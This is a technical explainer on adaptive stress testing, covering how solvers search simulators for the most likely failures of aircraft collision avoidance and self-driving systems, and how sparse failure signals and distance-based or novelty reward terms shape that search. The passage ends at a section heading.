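# Sparse failure signals and exploration algorithms in adaptive stress testing

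## How adaptive stress testing searches for a likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches a simulator for failures of safety-critical systems, such as driving programs and aircraft collision avoidance systems. Its goal is to find the most probable run that ends in failure. A search algorithm, the solver, controls the disturbances, which are the inputs that chance would otherwise decide, such as how a pedestrian moves, how large a sensor's errors are, and how a pilot flies before any warning sounds. The solver picks the disturbances for one time step, the simulator advances by that step, and the system under test reacts. This cycle repeats until the system fails or the run reaches its horizon, the maximum number of steps.

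The method dates from 2015, when Ritchie Lee and co-workers applied it to ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. They wanted probable failures because a solver with this much control can nearly always force some failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves across the centre line at the last moment, which no driving program could avoid. Engineers learn little about the program from such a crash, and a good deal more from one that needs only a slightly hesitant pedestrian and an ordinary sensor error.

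### The objective and the reward

Write $s_t$ for the state of the simulation at step $t$, meaning everything about the system under test and its surroundings, and $x_t$ for the disturbance at that step. A probability model, which engineers build from data or from expert judgement, gives $p(x_t \mid s_t)$, the probability of that disturbance in that state. The failure set $E$ contains every state that counts as a failure. For aircraft, Lee and colleagues put into $E$ any state in which two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. AST then looks for

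$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{n-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_n \in E,$$

where $n$ is the step at which the run ends. In words: multiply the probabilities of all the disturbances in a run, and find the run with the largest product that still ends in failure.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid because the model treats the disturbances at different steps as independent. This assumption affects which failures look likely. At ten steps a second, a sensor that stays wrong for two seconds counts as twenty separate unlikely errors, unless the modeller has built persistent faults into the state.

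Most solvers for this problem come from reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that improve their choices by trial and error. They need a reward, a number attached to every step, and they search for choices that make the sum of the rewards as large as possible. The objective above therefore has to become a reward. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, give a clean version with three cases:

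$$R(s_t, x_t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{when the run has just failed} \\ -\infty & \text{when step } T \text{ arrives without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the horizon. The reward is zero when a run reaches a failure, which ends the run. If a run reaches the horizon without a failure, the reward is the end penalty, which is infinite in this version. At every other step, the reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. This is never positive, because a probability never exceeds one. A disturbance with probability 0.9 lowers the total reward by about 0.1, and one with probability 0.001 lowers it by about 6.9.

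The logarithm is there because reinforcement learning adds rewards while the objective multiplies probabilities, and

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) = \log \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the failing run with the largest sum of log probabilities also has the largest product of probabilities. For example, two failing runs of three steps might have disturbances with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 in the first run and 0.3 at every step in the second. The products are 0.025 and 0.027, and the sums of the natural logarithms are −3.69 and −3.61. The second run ranks higher on both measures, although two steps in the first are likelier than any in the second. One very improbable disturbance can lower a run's probability more than several mildly improbable ones.

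Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) explain in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the end penalty makes even a highly improbable failing run score better than any run without a failure, and that among failing runs the more probable one scores better. In practice programmers replace the infinite penalty with a large finite number. If that number is smaller than the total penalty for the unlikely events needed to reach a failure, the best-scoring run is an uneventful one in which everybody behaves normally. Lee and colleagues use a slightly different form, with a constant bonus of zero or more at failure and an end penalty equal to the miss distance, a user-defined number for how close the run came to failing. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) still start from the same objective and the same three cases in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical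 Systems*, which tests collision avoidance on ships.

Continuous disturbances, such as an acceleration or a position error, can take any value in a range, so the model assigns them probability densities, which can exceed one. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, for example, peaks at a density of about 40. The logarithm of 40 is positive, so a step can receive a reward above the zero that marks a failure. Lee and colleagues report densities for their aircraft encounters ($5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ in one case) and call them an unnormalised measure of likelihood. These densities can rank runs under one model, but they are not the probabilities that the encounters will happen. The crosswalk experiments described below mostly use the Mahalanobis distance instead of densities. It measures how far a disturbance lies from the average one.

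*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) prints the per-step reward with the wrong sign, as minus the log-probability, which would reward the solver for choosing unlikely disturbances. The sign is correct in the paper's prose description and in the reward used in its experiments.

### What the simulator must provide

The solver needs only three functions from the simulator:

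- **Initialise** puts the simulation back into its starting state.
- **Step** applies one disturbance, moves the simulation forward by one time step, and returns the probability of that disturbance along with a yes or no for failure.
- **Is-terminal** reports whether the run is over, either because the system has failed or because the run has reached the horizon.

None of these functions exposes internal state, so they can be used with real products, which makers often supply as compiled programs. The Federal Aviation Administration gave Lee and colleagues ACAS X as a compiled program, and it kept an internal memory between calls that outsiders could not read or set.

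When the simulator's state is hidden, the solver has difficulty working out what to do next. AST avoids this problem by making the simulator deterministic. An ordinary simulator draws random numbers, so two runs from the same start come out differently. In AST, the solver supplies either the disturbances themselves or the seeds for the simulator's pseudorandom number generator, a routine that turns a given seed into a fixed series of random-looking numbers. The same start and the same disturbances then produce the same run every time.

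The solver can therefore return to any earlier point by replay. To get back to step 40, it calls initialise and repeats the first forty disturbances. It can also use the list of disturbances so far to identify the state it cannot see. Each list leads to only one state, although two different lists may lead to the same state without the solver detecting it. Getting back to step 40 takes forty calls to the step function, and in a detailed simulator those calls account for most of the computation. Both uses require every random process in the simulator to draw on the generator that the solver controls, as Lee and colleagues state.

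Ship simulators have the same problem today. Sitorus and colleagues link separately compiled models of a vessel's subsystems, and their solver observes only part of the resulting state. They give the solver a neural network with a memory of earlier observations, which again substitute for the unobserved part of the state.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Papers on AST describe the search as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of making choices step by step. In this model, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and choice.

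A **policy** is a rule that gives the next disturbance, or a probability distribution over possible disturbances, for each state or history. The **value** of a state is the expected total reward from that state onwards under a given policy. In AST, a state has a high value when fairly ordinary disturbances can lead from it to failure.

The **discount factor**, a number between zero and one, shrinks rewards that lie further in the future. With a factor of 0.99, a reward counts for 1 percent less with every step of delay. Lee and colleagues set the factor to one, because the sum of rewards matches the probability of the run only at that value. Koren and Kochenderfer use 0.99 in the Go-Explore paper, so the likelihood penalty for the hundredth disturbance counts for about 37 percent as much as the penalty for the first. This slightly favors runs whose improbable disturbances come late. I expect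 the effect to matter little over 50 steps and more over several hundred.

**Exploration** means trying disturbances whose effects are still unknown. **Exploitation** means repeating and refining the choices that have scored best so far. AST first needs exploration to find a failure, then exploitation to turn it into a more probable one.

### The crosswalk simulation

Most of the experiments that compare solvers use one small driving scene. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) introduced this deliberately simple scene in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. A car drives along a two-lane neighbourhood road at 25 miles per hour (11.17 metres per second) towards a crosswalk, where a pedestrian is about to cross. There is no other traffic.

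The system under test is a modified Intelligent Driver Model. The original model, a formula for following another vehicle in the same lane, computes the car's acceleration from its desired speed, the gap to the vehicle in front and the difference in their speeds. The modified version treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle in front, which makes the car brake hard, and ignores anyone who is not in the road. Koren and colleagues say this model is not safe, because it fails when someone steps quickly off the kerb. They wanted a driver with a known weakness to see whether the search would find it.

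At each step the solver chooses six numbers for the pedestrian:

- the acceleration along the road and across it (two components);
- the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's velocity (two components);
- the error in its measurement of the pedestrian's position (two components).

A simple filter smooths the measurements before they reach the driver model. The solver can cause a collision through unusual pedestrian movement, sensor errors, or both. The probability model is a normal distribution centred on zero for all six numbers, so the most probable case is a pedestrian walking straight at a constant speed and a sensor making no errors. The paper acknowledges that this model omits how real pedestrians react to the car and how their attention to it varies.

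The scene varies from paper to paper, so results from different versions do not measure the same difficulty. In the 2019 experiments, the pedestrian starts either 2 or 4 metres from the centre of the car's lane and walks at 1.4 metres per second. Another version has two pedestrians. In the 2021 experiments by Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, the car starts 55 metres away, and the pedestrian starts 1.9 metres from the lane's centre and walks at 1.0 metre per second. Walking straight on, that pedestrian reaches the middle of the lane after about two seconds, while the car needs almost five to arrive even without braking, so a collision requires some unusual behaviour. From the 4-metre start in the 2019 paper, a pedestrian who does nothing unusual walks into the car's path around the time the car arrives.

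### What one likely failure is good for

The 4-metre start also produced the more useful collision. The pedestrian walks normally, but the car disregards the pedestrian until they are in the road, when it has little time to respond. The obvious remedy is to make the car account for pedestrians who are still beyond the kerb. From the 2-metre start, both of the solvers that Koren and colleagues tried had the pedestrian turn towards the car, and the researchers blamed the pedestrian. The search found this collision, which gives the car's designer nothing to fix, because the failure set contained every collision, whoever caused it. They suggest narrowing the set to collisions for which the car is responsible, but this would require a formal definition of blame on the road.

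"Most likely" also means most likely under the model. In some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found, an aircraft suddenly climbs or dives towards another as the two are about to pass. Real pilots do this even less often than the model predicts, partly because ACAS X warns them of nearby traffic well in advance and the simulation leaves out the effect of those warnings.

AST searches for the most likely failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this task from finding any failure and from estimating the total probability of failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer argue that AST's answer still gives a bound, because no other failure can be more likely than the most likely one. The bound applies to each failing run individually, and only if the search has found the true maximum, which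 they admit it may miss by settling on a local one. It puts no useful limit on the total probability of failure. If a million different runs end in a crash and each has a probability of one in a hundred million, the system crashes once in a hundred runs, even though the most likely failure looks negligible. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) makes the related criticism that methods of this kind tend to converge on a single failing run and so miss the range of ways in which a system can fail.

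A search that finds no failure is even harder to interpret. When a search of an aircraft encounter found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible from that starting position or whether the solver had missed one.

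## Why rare failures leave the search without guidance

A solver starts with no failing run, so only the scores of its non-failing runs can guide what it tries next. Each of those runs receives the same end penalty, which Koren and colleagues set at 100,000 in their crosswalk example. Unless the programmer adds a term for distance, the penalty is the same whether the car misses the pedestrian by ten centimetres or the pedestrian never leaves the kerb. A larger penalty would not help, because it would lower all the non-failing scores equally and leave their order unchanged.

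That order comes from the per-step penalty for unlikely disturbances, which is smallest when the pedestrian walks normally and the sensor makes no errors. A mature system handles ordinary behaviour, and Corso and colleagues note that safety validation often comes late in development, when failures can be extremely rare. The best-scoring runs are therefore uneventful. A solver that imitates its best runs so far drifts towards ordinary disturbances and away from the unusual ones needed to cause a failure. Koren and Kochenderfer warn that it may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never find a failure.

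The likelihood penalty steers the search away from failures only where ordinary behaviour is safe. In Koren and Kochenderfer's easy crosswalk scene, a pedestrian who does nothing unusual walks into the car's path, so the same penalty leads the search to a collision. The penalty is also useful once the solver has two failing runs to compare, because it favours the more likely one. A programmer could switch it off until the first failure is found so that it doesn't mislead the search, but all the non-failing runs would then score the same.

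### A failure that needs eight unusual disturbances

Suppose a run lasts eight steps, and the disturbance at each step is independently either ordinary, with probability 0.9, or unusual, with probability 0.1. The system fails only if all eight disturbances are unusual. The probability of that is $0.1^8 = 10^{-8}$, so random sampling needs 100 million runs on average to produce one failure. After 100 million runs, there is still a 37 percent chance of having seen no failure, and a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one requires about 300 million runs.

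With natural logarithms and an end penalty of 100,000, the scores come out like this:

| Unusual disturbances in the run | Expected number in 100 million runs | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 million | −100,000.8 |
| 4 | 459,000 | −100,009.6 |
| 7 | 72 | −100,016.2 |
| 8 (failure) | 1 | −18.4 |

Each of the first seven unusual disturbances lowers the score, and the eighth causes a failure and raises the score by almost 100,000. About 72 runs out of 100 million come within one disturbance of failure, and all of them score worse than the 43 million runs with no unusual disturbances. A neural network trained on these scores would learn to avoid unusual disturbances long before it produced a failure.

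The solver can sample options in different proportions than they occur by chance. If it tossed a fair coin at each step, it would find this failure about once in 256 runs, but that rate is so high only because the toy problem has two options per step. In the crosswalk scene, the solver picks six numbers at every step, and dividing each into just "high" and "low" gives 64 combinations. A failure that required one particular combination eight times in a row would turn up about once in 280 trillion uniformly sampled runs. The actual odds are better because many different movements end in the same collision, but nobody knows beforehand how many.

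### How often tested systems fail

Researchers have measured failure rates for several systems under ordinary random sampling. Lee and colleagues reproduce Federal Aviation Administration figures for ACAS X. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested neural networks that drive a simulated car or keep a simulated humanoid standing. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran 100,000 random tests on each of four agents trained on standard control tasks.

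| System | Failure rate per run | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, 75 million simulated encounters | 1 in 2,800 | Lee and colleagues |
| ACAS X, 6 million simulated encounters | 1 in 5,700 | Lee and colleagues |
| Car driving on a track | 1 in 1,000 (median of five agents) | Uesato and colleagues |
| Humanoid, standing | 1 in 110,000 (median of five agents) | Uesato and colleagues |
| Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 1 in 440 | Lin and colleagues |
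| Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) | 1 in 610 | Lin and colleagues |
| Mountain Car (driving out of a valley) | 1 in 1,800 | Lin and colleagues |
| Humanoid, walking | 1 in 890 | Lin and colleagues |

These rates are all far higher than the toy example's one in 100 million, and in a fast simulator random sampling would find most of these failures within an hour or so. But the sample is skewed toward high rates, because researchers can generally publish a rate only if the system fails often enough for them to measure it. Lin and colleagues retrained their agents until each failed at least once and fewer than 500 times in 100,000 tests, which excluded any agent with no failures. The ACAS X figures also count only encounters, in which aircraft have already come near each other.

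Random testing of the standing humanoid took 77 hours on average to produce the first fall. For a 95 percent chance of seeing even one fall, Uesato and colleagues would have needed over 300,000 runs, more than they had used to train the agent. At that speed, about two and a half seconds a run, the toy example's 100 million runs would take eight years. Uesato and colleagues also describe a hypothetical car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident that its car is good enough.

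Standard methods for simulating rare events cannot guide the search when the only signal is whether a failure occurred, because they work by gradually improving a continuous score. For this reason, Uesato and colleagues reject them for the humanoid.

Lin and colleagues' experiments show how a search can suffer when its score is a poor guide to failures. Their methods choose only the starting conditions of a run and use the tested agent's own reward as the score, so this is not AST, but the difficulty is much the same. In Cart Pole, every test that the agent passes earns exactly 500 points. An evolutionary search that favours low-scoring tests needed 1,617 tests on average to find a first failure there, compared with 492 for random testing, because it concentrated its tests in a few regions without any information about which ones mattered. In Mountain Car, low-scoring tests surround the failures,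 and the same search needed 656 tests, compared with 2,177 for random testing. In Lunar Lander, some harmless tests far from the failures also score low, and the search did about as well as random testing (567 tests compared with 533).

### Longer runs and finer time steps

Lengthening a run can make a failure easier or much harder to find by chance. If the toy's run lasted 50 steps and any eight unusual disturbances in a row still caused the failure, the streak could begin at any of 43 steps, and random sampling would need only about 2.6 million runs. If the failure needed twelve unusual disturbances in a row from the first step, random sampling would need a trillion runs. In both cases, each added step multiplies the number of possible runs, so a solver cannot try them all.

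Programmers can also lengthen a run without adding any time to it, by dividing the same few seconds into smaller steps. Suppose a random acceleration with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ acts on the pedestrian during each step of length $dt$, independently of the other steps. After a time $T$ there have been $T/dt$ steps, and each has added its acceleration times $dt$ to the velocity. The variance of the velocity is then

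$$\operatorname{Var}(v_T) = \frac{T}{dt}\,\sigma^2\,dt^2 = \sigma^2\,T\,dt.$$

Halving the step halves this variance because twice as many random pushes, each lasting half as long, cancel one another more thoroughly.

Shortening the time step can make rare events much rarer. Suppose a pedestrian's accelerations over five seconds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second squared, and a collision requires the pedestrian to gain 2 metres per second. That gain occurs about once in 430 runs with a step of 0.1 seconds, but about once in 32,000 with a step of 0.05 seconds. Koren and Kochenderfer make their hardest crosswalk scene this way, by dividing the same five seconds into 100 steps instead of 50.

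The finer step also makes the same change in speed less likely. The most likely way to gain those 2 metres per second is a constant acceleration, and if $\sigma$ stays the same, its penalty in log-probability, leaving out constants, doubles from 4 to 8. The modelled pedestrian therefore walks more steadily, which is an unintended change. A modeller can cancel the effect by doubling the variance of the acceleration whenever the step is halved. Without that correction, a comparison between two step lengths also compares two different models of how pedestrians walk.

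Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty outside safety testing. In *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, Park, Kim and Kim (2021) compare random walks of equal duration. They find that a walk with smaller steps is less likely to leave a box around its starting point, which they attribute to the steps being independent. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) examines an agent that takes a random action with a fixed probability at every time step. As the time step shrinks towards zero, the randomness averages out and the agent will probably not explore at all.

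López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, drove a simulated robot arm with pure noise for 50 steps at a time. With independent noise, the gripper's maximum distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 centimetres. With noise of the same variance that changed more slowly, so that successive values resembled each other, the average was 47.0 or 61.4 centimetres, depending on how slowly the noise changed.

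An AST solver could also draw correlated disturbances. The likelihood penalty is calculated separately for each step and then summed, so a correlated series receives the same penalty on average as an independent one with the same spread at each step. However, exploring more widely does not guarantee success. In López and Cruz's training experiments, correlated noise clearly sped up learning when the arm only had to reach a point. When it had to pick up a block and place it, 15 of the 48 noise schedules slowed learning, and the rest made no clear difference or helped.

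### Hard exploration and Montezuma's Revenge

Reinforcement learning researchers call a task like this a **hard-exploration** problem, in which rewards are so rare that an agent using trial and error seldom receives one to learn from. Their standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player moves through chambers, collecting keys and treasure and avoiding traps. To reach the first key, the player must climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb up a third ladder. The game gives no points until the player has the key.

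Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of these five feats. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They also use a simpler problem, the blind cliff walk, in which one of two actions moves the player forward and the other sends the player over a cliff and back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. With $N$ positions to pass, random play needs on the order of $2^N$ steps to earn it, so each extra position doubles the number of steps.

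AST has the same structure as the video game Montezuma's Revenge when a failure depends on a long chain of disturbances and the solver gets no credit for completing part of the chain. This resemblance has been useful in practice. Go-Explore and the backward algorithm both became known for their results on the game before Koren and Kochenderfer adapted them to AST.

In some respects AST is easier than the game that Salimans and Chen's agent learned to play. Their demonstration lasted about 15 minutes, whereas a crosswalk run lasts a few seconds and has 50 or 100 steps. An AST solver can also return exactly to a promising beginning by replaying it. Game-playing agents often have to cope with surprises. Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500 under near-ideal conditions, but averaged 10,000 when the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time. An AST solver does not have to cope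 with such surprises, because it can replay the exact sequence of disturbances that caused a probable failure, even if a slightly different sequence would have done no harm.

In other respects, AST is harder than Montezuma's Revenge. An AST solver is penalized for every unusual disturbance from the first step, whereas the game takes no points from a player who tries something odd before finding the key. A player also knows that the first room contains a key, but the solver may be searching for a failure that does not exist.

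## Rewards that tell the search how close it came

A distance reward makes the end penalty smaller for runs that came closer to failing. This lets the solver rank runs before it has found a failure. If the programmer makes the distance reward large enough, it also outweighs the likelihood penalty, which otherwise favours uneventful runs.

### The reward with a distance term

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer add two optional terms to the three-case reward. With all constants positive, it becomes

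$$R(s_t, x_t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{when the run has just failed} \\ -\alpha - \beta f(s_T) & \text{when step } T \text{ arrives without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) - \eta\, h(s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the end penalty, $f$ is the miss distance and $\beta$ is the penalty per unit of that distance. $h$ is an optional penalty at every step, such as the current distance between the car and the pedestrian, and $\eta$ is its weight.

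The signs of these constants need checking before reuse. The formulation paper subtracts $\alpha$ and $\beta f$, as above, but lists $\alpha$ as 10,000 and $\beta$ as 1,000 for a pole-balancing example, and $\alpha$ as −100,000 and $\beta$ as −10,000 for the crosswalk. Taken literally, the crosswalk values would give the solver a reward of 100,000 for avoiding a collision and another 10,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. The paper's prose makes clear that both terms were meant as penalties.

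In the crosswalk example, $f$ is the distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the run. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer say that including this distance in the reward moves the pedestrian towards the car early in training and can speed up the search significantly, but they give no figures.

For aircraft, Lee and colleagues use the straight-line distance between the two aircraft at their closest approach. The formulation paper, however, lists an infinite end penalty and no distance term for the aircraft tests. It cites a 2015 conference paper on the same system, so the two descriptions may refer to different versions of the experiment.

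Closest approach is only a rough measure of how near an encounter came to failure. Lee and colleagues call it a good measure because it shrinks as the aircraft near each other and reaches its minimum at a near-collision, but their failure set is a flat cylinder, 500 feet in radius and extending only 100 feet above and below. Two aircraft that pass 499 feet apart horizontally and 99 feet apart vertically count as a failure at a straight-line distance of 509 feet, while two that pass directly above one another with a gap of 150 feet do not. A solver guided by straight-line distance would therefore treat an encounter with a 400-foot vertical gap as closer to failure than a level one with a 600-foot horizontal gap, although the level one is much closer.

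A measure that matches the failure set would divide the horizontal gap by 500 and the vertical gap by 100, then take the larger result. This value is below one exactly when the encounter is a failure. The encounter with the vertical gap scores 4, and the level one scores 1.2.

### How large the constants must be

A run's negative log-likelihood, $C$, is the sum of $-\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ over its steps. If we leave out the per-step term for now, a failing run scores $-C_F$, and a run without a failure scores $-C_N - \alpha - \beta d$, where $d$ is its miss distance. The distance appears only in the second expression, so even a badly chosen distance measure cannot change the order of the failing runs, and the most likely failure still ranks first among them.

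A failing run must also outrank the runs that did not fail, which requires

$$C_F < C_N + \alpha + \beta d.$$

Among runs that don't fail, the highest-scoring is an uneventful one that ends very close to failure, with $d$ near zero. A safe $\alpha$ is therefore larger than the likelihood penalty of the least likely failure the engineers still care about, minus the penalty of the most ordinary run. In the eight-step example from the previous section, the failure has a penalty of 18.4 and the uneventful run 0.8, so any $\alpha$ above 17.6 is enough.

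The weight $\beta$ has a minimum too, if the distance is to guide the search. Suppose that the miss distance in that example is the number of steps at which the disturbance was still ordinary. With $\alpha$ at 100, the scores are:

| Unusual disturbances | No distance term | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100.8 | −108.8 | −180.8 |
| 4 | −109.6 | −113.6 | −149.6 |
| 7 | −116.2 | −117.2 | −126.2 |
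| 8 (failure) | −18.4 | −18.4 | −18.4 |

With $\beta$ at 1, the search still drifts away from the failure, but more slowly. Replacing an ordinary disturbance with an unusual one lowers the log-likelihood by $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$, so a step closer to failure has to add more than that to the reward. In general, $\beta$ must exceed the drop in log-likelihood from reducing the miss distance by one unit.

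The crosswalk values are far above both minimums. At 10,000 per metre, one millimetre of final distance counts as much as ten steps whose disturbances each lie at a Mahalanobis distance of one from the average. Likelihood therefore has practically no influence on the search before the first collision.

Lee and colleagues have no separate $\alpha$ and require only that the gap between their bonus for a failure and the miss-distance penalty be "sufficiently large". In an encounter without a failure, the two aircraft are always at least 100 feet apart, so the smallest possible penalty in feet is 100. Even with a bonus of zero, a failure can therefore be up to $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) times less likely than a harmless encounter and still score higher. In metres, the smallest penalty would be about 30 and the factor about $10^{13}$. Either factor would probably be large enough for these encounters,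 but a change of units should not alter what counts as an acceptable failure, and a separate $\alpha$ keeps it from doing so.

In their differential version of AST, distance does affect how failures are ranked. This version runs ACAS X and the older system, TCAS, in parallel with the same random seeds, looking for encounters in which only ACAS X fails. The reward adds the miss distance of the TCAS simulation to the score, so among these encounters, ten extra feet of separation under TCAS count as much as a 22,000-fold increase in likelihood. The search therefore trades off the likelihood of the failure against the size of the contrast between the systems.

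The crosswalk reward also departs slightly from likelihood because it subtracts the Mahalanobis distance, while the logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of that distance. For example, if one failing two-step run has distances of 3 and 0 and another has distances of 2 and 2, the first gets the higher reward (−3 against −4), but the second is about 1.6 times as probable.

### Terms paid at every step

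A penalty at every step gives the solver earlier feedback, but it also applies to failing runs and can change which of them scores highest. Suppose two runs both start with the pedestrian 10 metres from the car and end in a collision after four steps. In run A, the distances before each step are 10, 8, 6 and 3 metres, and the likelihood cost is 5. In run B, they are 10, 4, 2 and 1 metres, and the likelihood cost is 7. Run A is about 7.4 times as probable as run B.

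| Reward | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | −5 | −7 |
| Likelihood, minus the distance at every step | −32 | −24 |
| Likelihood, plus the reduction in distance at every step | +5 | +3 |

Subtracting the distance gives the less likely run the higher score because its pedestrian got close sooner. Rewarding each reduction in distance instead keeps the more likely run ahead, because both pedestrians cover the same 10 metres and both runs therefore receive the same 10 points.

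This is an instance of a general result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide a learner. They proved that an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$, the potential, is any function of the state. In the example, $\Phi$ is minus the distance and $\gamma$ is one. The sum over a run then collapses to

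$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0),$$

so the route between the two ends makes no difference. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, any other kind of addition can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the problem.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, describes a learner that controlled a simulated bicycle. It received a reward for progress towards its goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. An AST solver that received a bonus for every step spent near the car could similarly keep the pedestrian beside the car for the rest of the run.

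For the guarantee to hold, the potential must be zero wherever a run can end, including at the horizon. If a pedestrian has closed from 10 metres to 6 when time runs out, the run has earned 4 points, and the jump to a potential of zero adds another 6. The total is 10 points, the same as for every other run from that start. An algorithm that learns from individual steps may still benefit from this potential, but one that compares only the totals of whole runs learns nothing new from it.

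In AST, a programmer can deliberately break the rule at the horizon and leave the final potential at minus the distance. The 6-metre run then totals 4 points, which is the distance reward at the end of the run plus a constant. The failing runs keep their order as long as every failure has the same potential. If the potential at a collision were instead minus the distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian, a 20-centimetre difference at 10,000 points per metre would change the total by 2,000 points, far more than any plausible difference in likelihood.

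### Where distance misleads

Final distance and closest approach can rank the same runs in opposite orders. A car travelling at 11.17 metres per second that misses a pedestrian by ten centimetres and drives on for two seconds ends the run 22 metres away. A car that stops 3 metres short of a pedestrian in the road ends it 3 metres away, so final distance rewards the safe stop more than the near miss. Closest approach corrects this, but the simulator then has to store the smallest distance so far, and a solver that receives only the current positions can't determine how much of its score is already fixed.

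In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tested a crosswalk scene with two cars and two pedestrians. They used an end penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 per unit of distance between car and pedestrian. In all 25 failures the search returned, the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved too close to it. The distance term may partly explain this result, because it rewards the solver for bringing car and pedestrian together, which is easy when the car is stopped. These failures are not useful, because the car could have done nothing to avoid them.

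A reward based on distance can also steer the search away from a failure. Suppose a collision requires the pedestrian to step back onto the kerb, so that the car stops braking, and then to step out again. The step back increases the distance, so a solver that changes one movement at a time gets a worse score until it has found both movements.

Some measures of how close a run came to failure are too erratic to guide the search, as in the flight management tests described in the next section. A slightly different series of disturbances produces a very different value. Averaging repeated runs does not help, because a deterministic simulator returns the same value each time.

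When a system can fail in several ways, the programmer must decide how to compare the distances to each kind of failure. In the pole-balancing example of Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, the controller fails if the pole tips too far or the cart moves too far from its starting point. They use a normalised distance to the failure states, which puts an angle and a length on one scale. If the reward term measures the distance to the nearest failure, the solver tends to pursue whichever kind looks nearest, and the scaling partly determines which kind that is.

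Many software faults have no useful measure of distance to failure. A program that crashes on one particular sequence of messages may run normally until the last message arrives. Lee and colleagues recommend a large constant penalty in such cases, which produces the flat reward described in the previous section. Koren and Kochenderfer later removed the distance term from the crosswalk tests to see which solvers could work without it.

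### Rewards for fault and for novelty

Corso, Du and colleagues tried two changes to the reward to find more useful failures. One uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines safe distances and how a car should respond when a distance becomes unsafe. They count a collision as a failure only if the car broke the rules in more than a chosen share of the time steps. In the reward, they replace the distance at the end of a run with the share of time steps in which the car broke the rules.

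After training a policy with each reward, they sampled 1,000 runs from it. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in most collisions. With the new reward, the car had broken the rules in every collision, and in most of them it had done so for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

The printed formula subtracts the share of improper steps, which would penalise the behaviour the authors wanted to encourage, so this is probably another sign error. The measure also gives the search little guidance far from a failure. Under the rules, a response is improper only when the situation is already dangerous, so all runs in which the pedestrian stays well clear of the car receive the same score.

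Their other change is a novelty bonus. When a run fails, the solver receives a reward proportional to the average distance between its path and those of the best failures already found. To compare two paths, they divide each into the same number of segments, find the centre of each segment and average the distances between matching centres. The numbers of failures found with the same number of search iterations were:

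| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | With novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Car too close to pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Car too close to pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Car too close to the other car | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two kinds of weakness that the ordinary search had missed. However, the highest-scoring failure is no longer necessarily the most likely one, since a bonus of 3 is enough to rank a failure above another that is 20 times more probable. The bonus also does not help find the first failure, because it does not change the scores of runs that do not fail.

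### Dangerous states labelled by people

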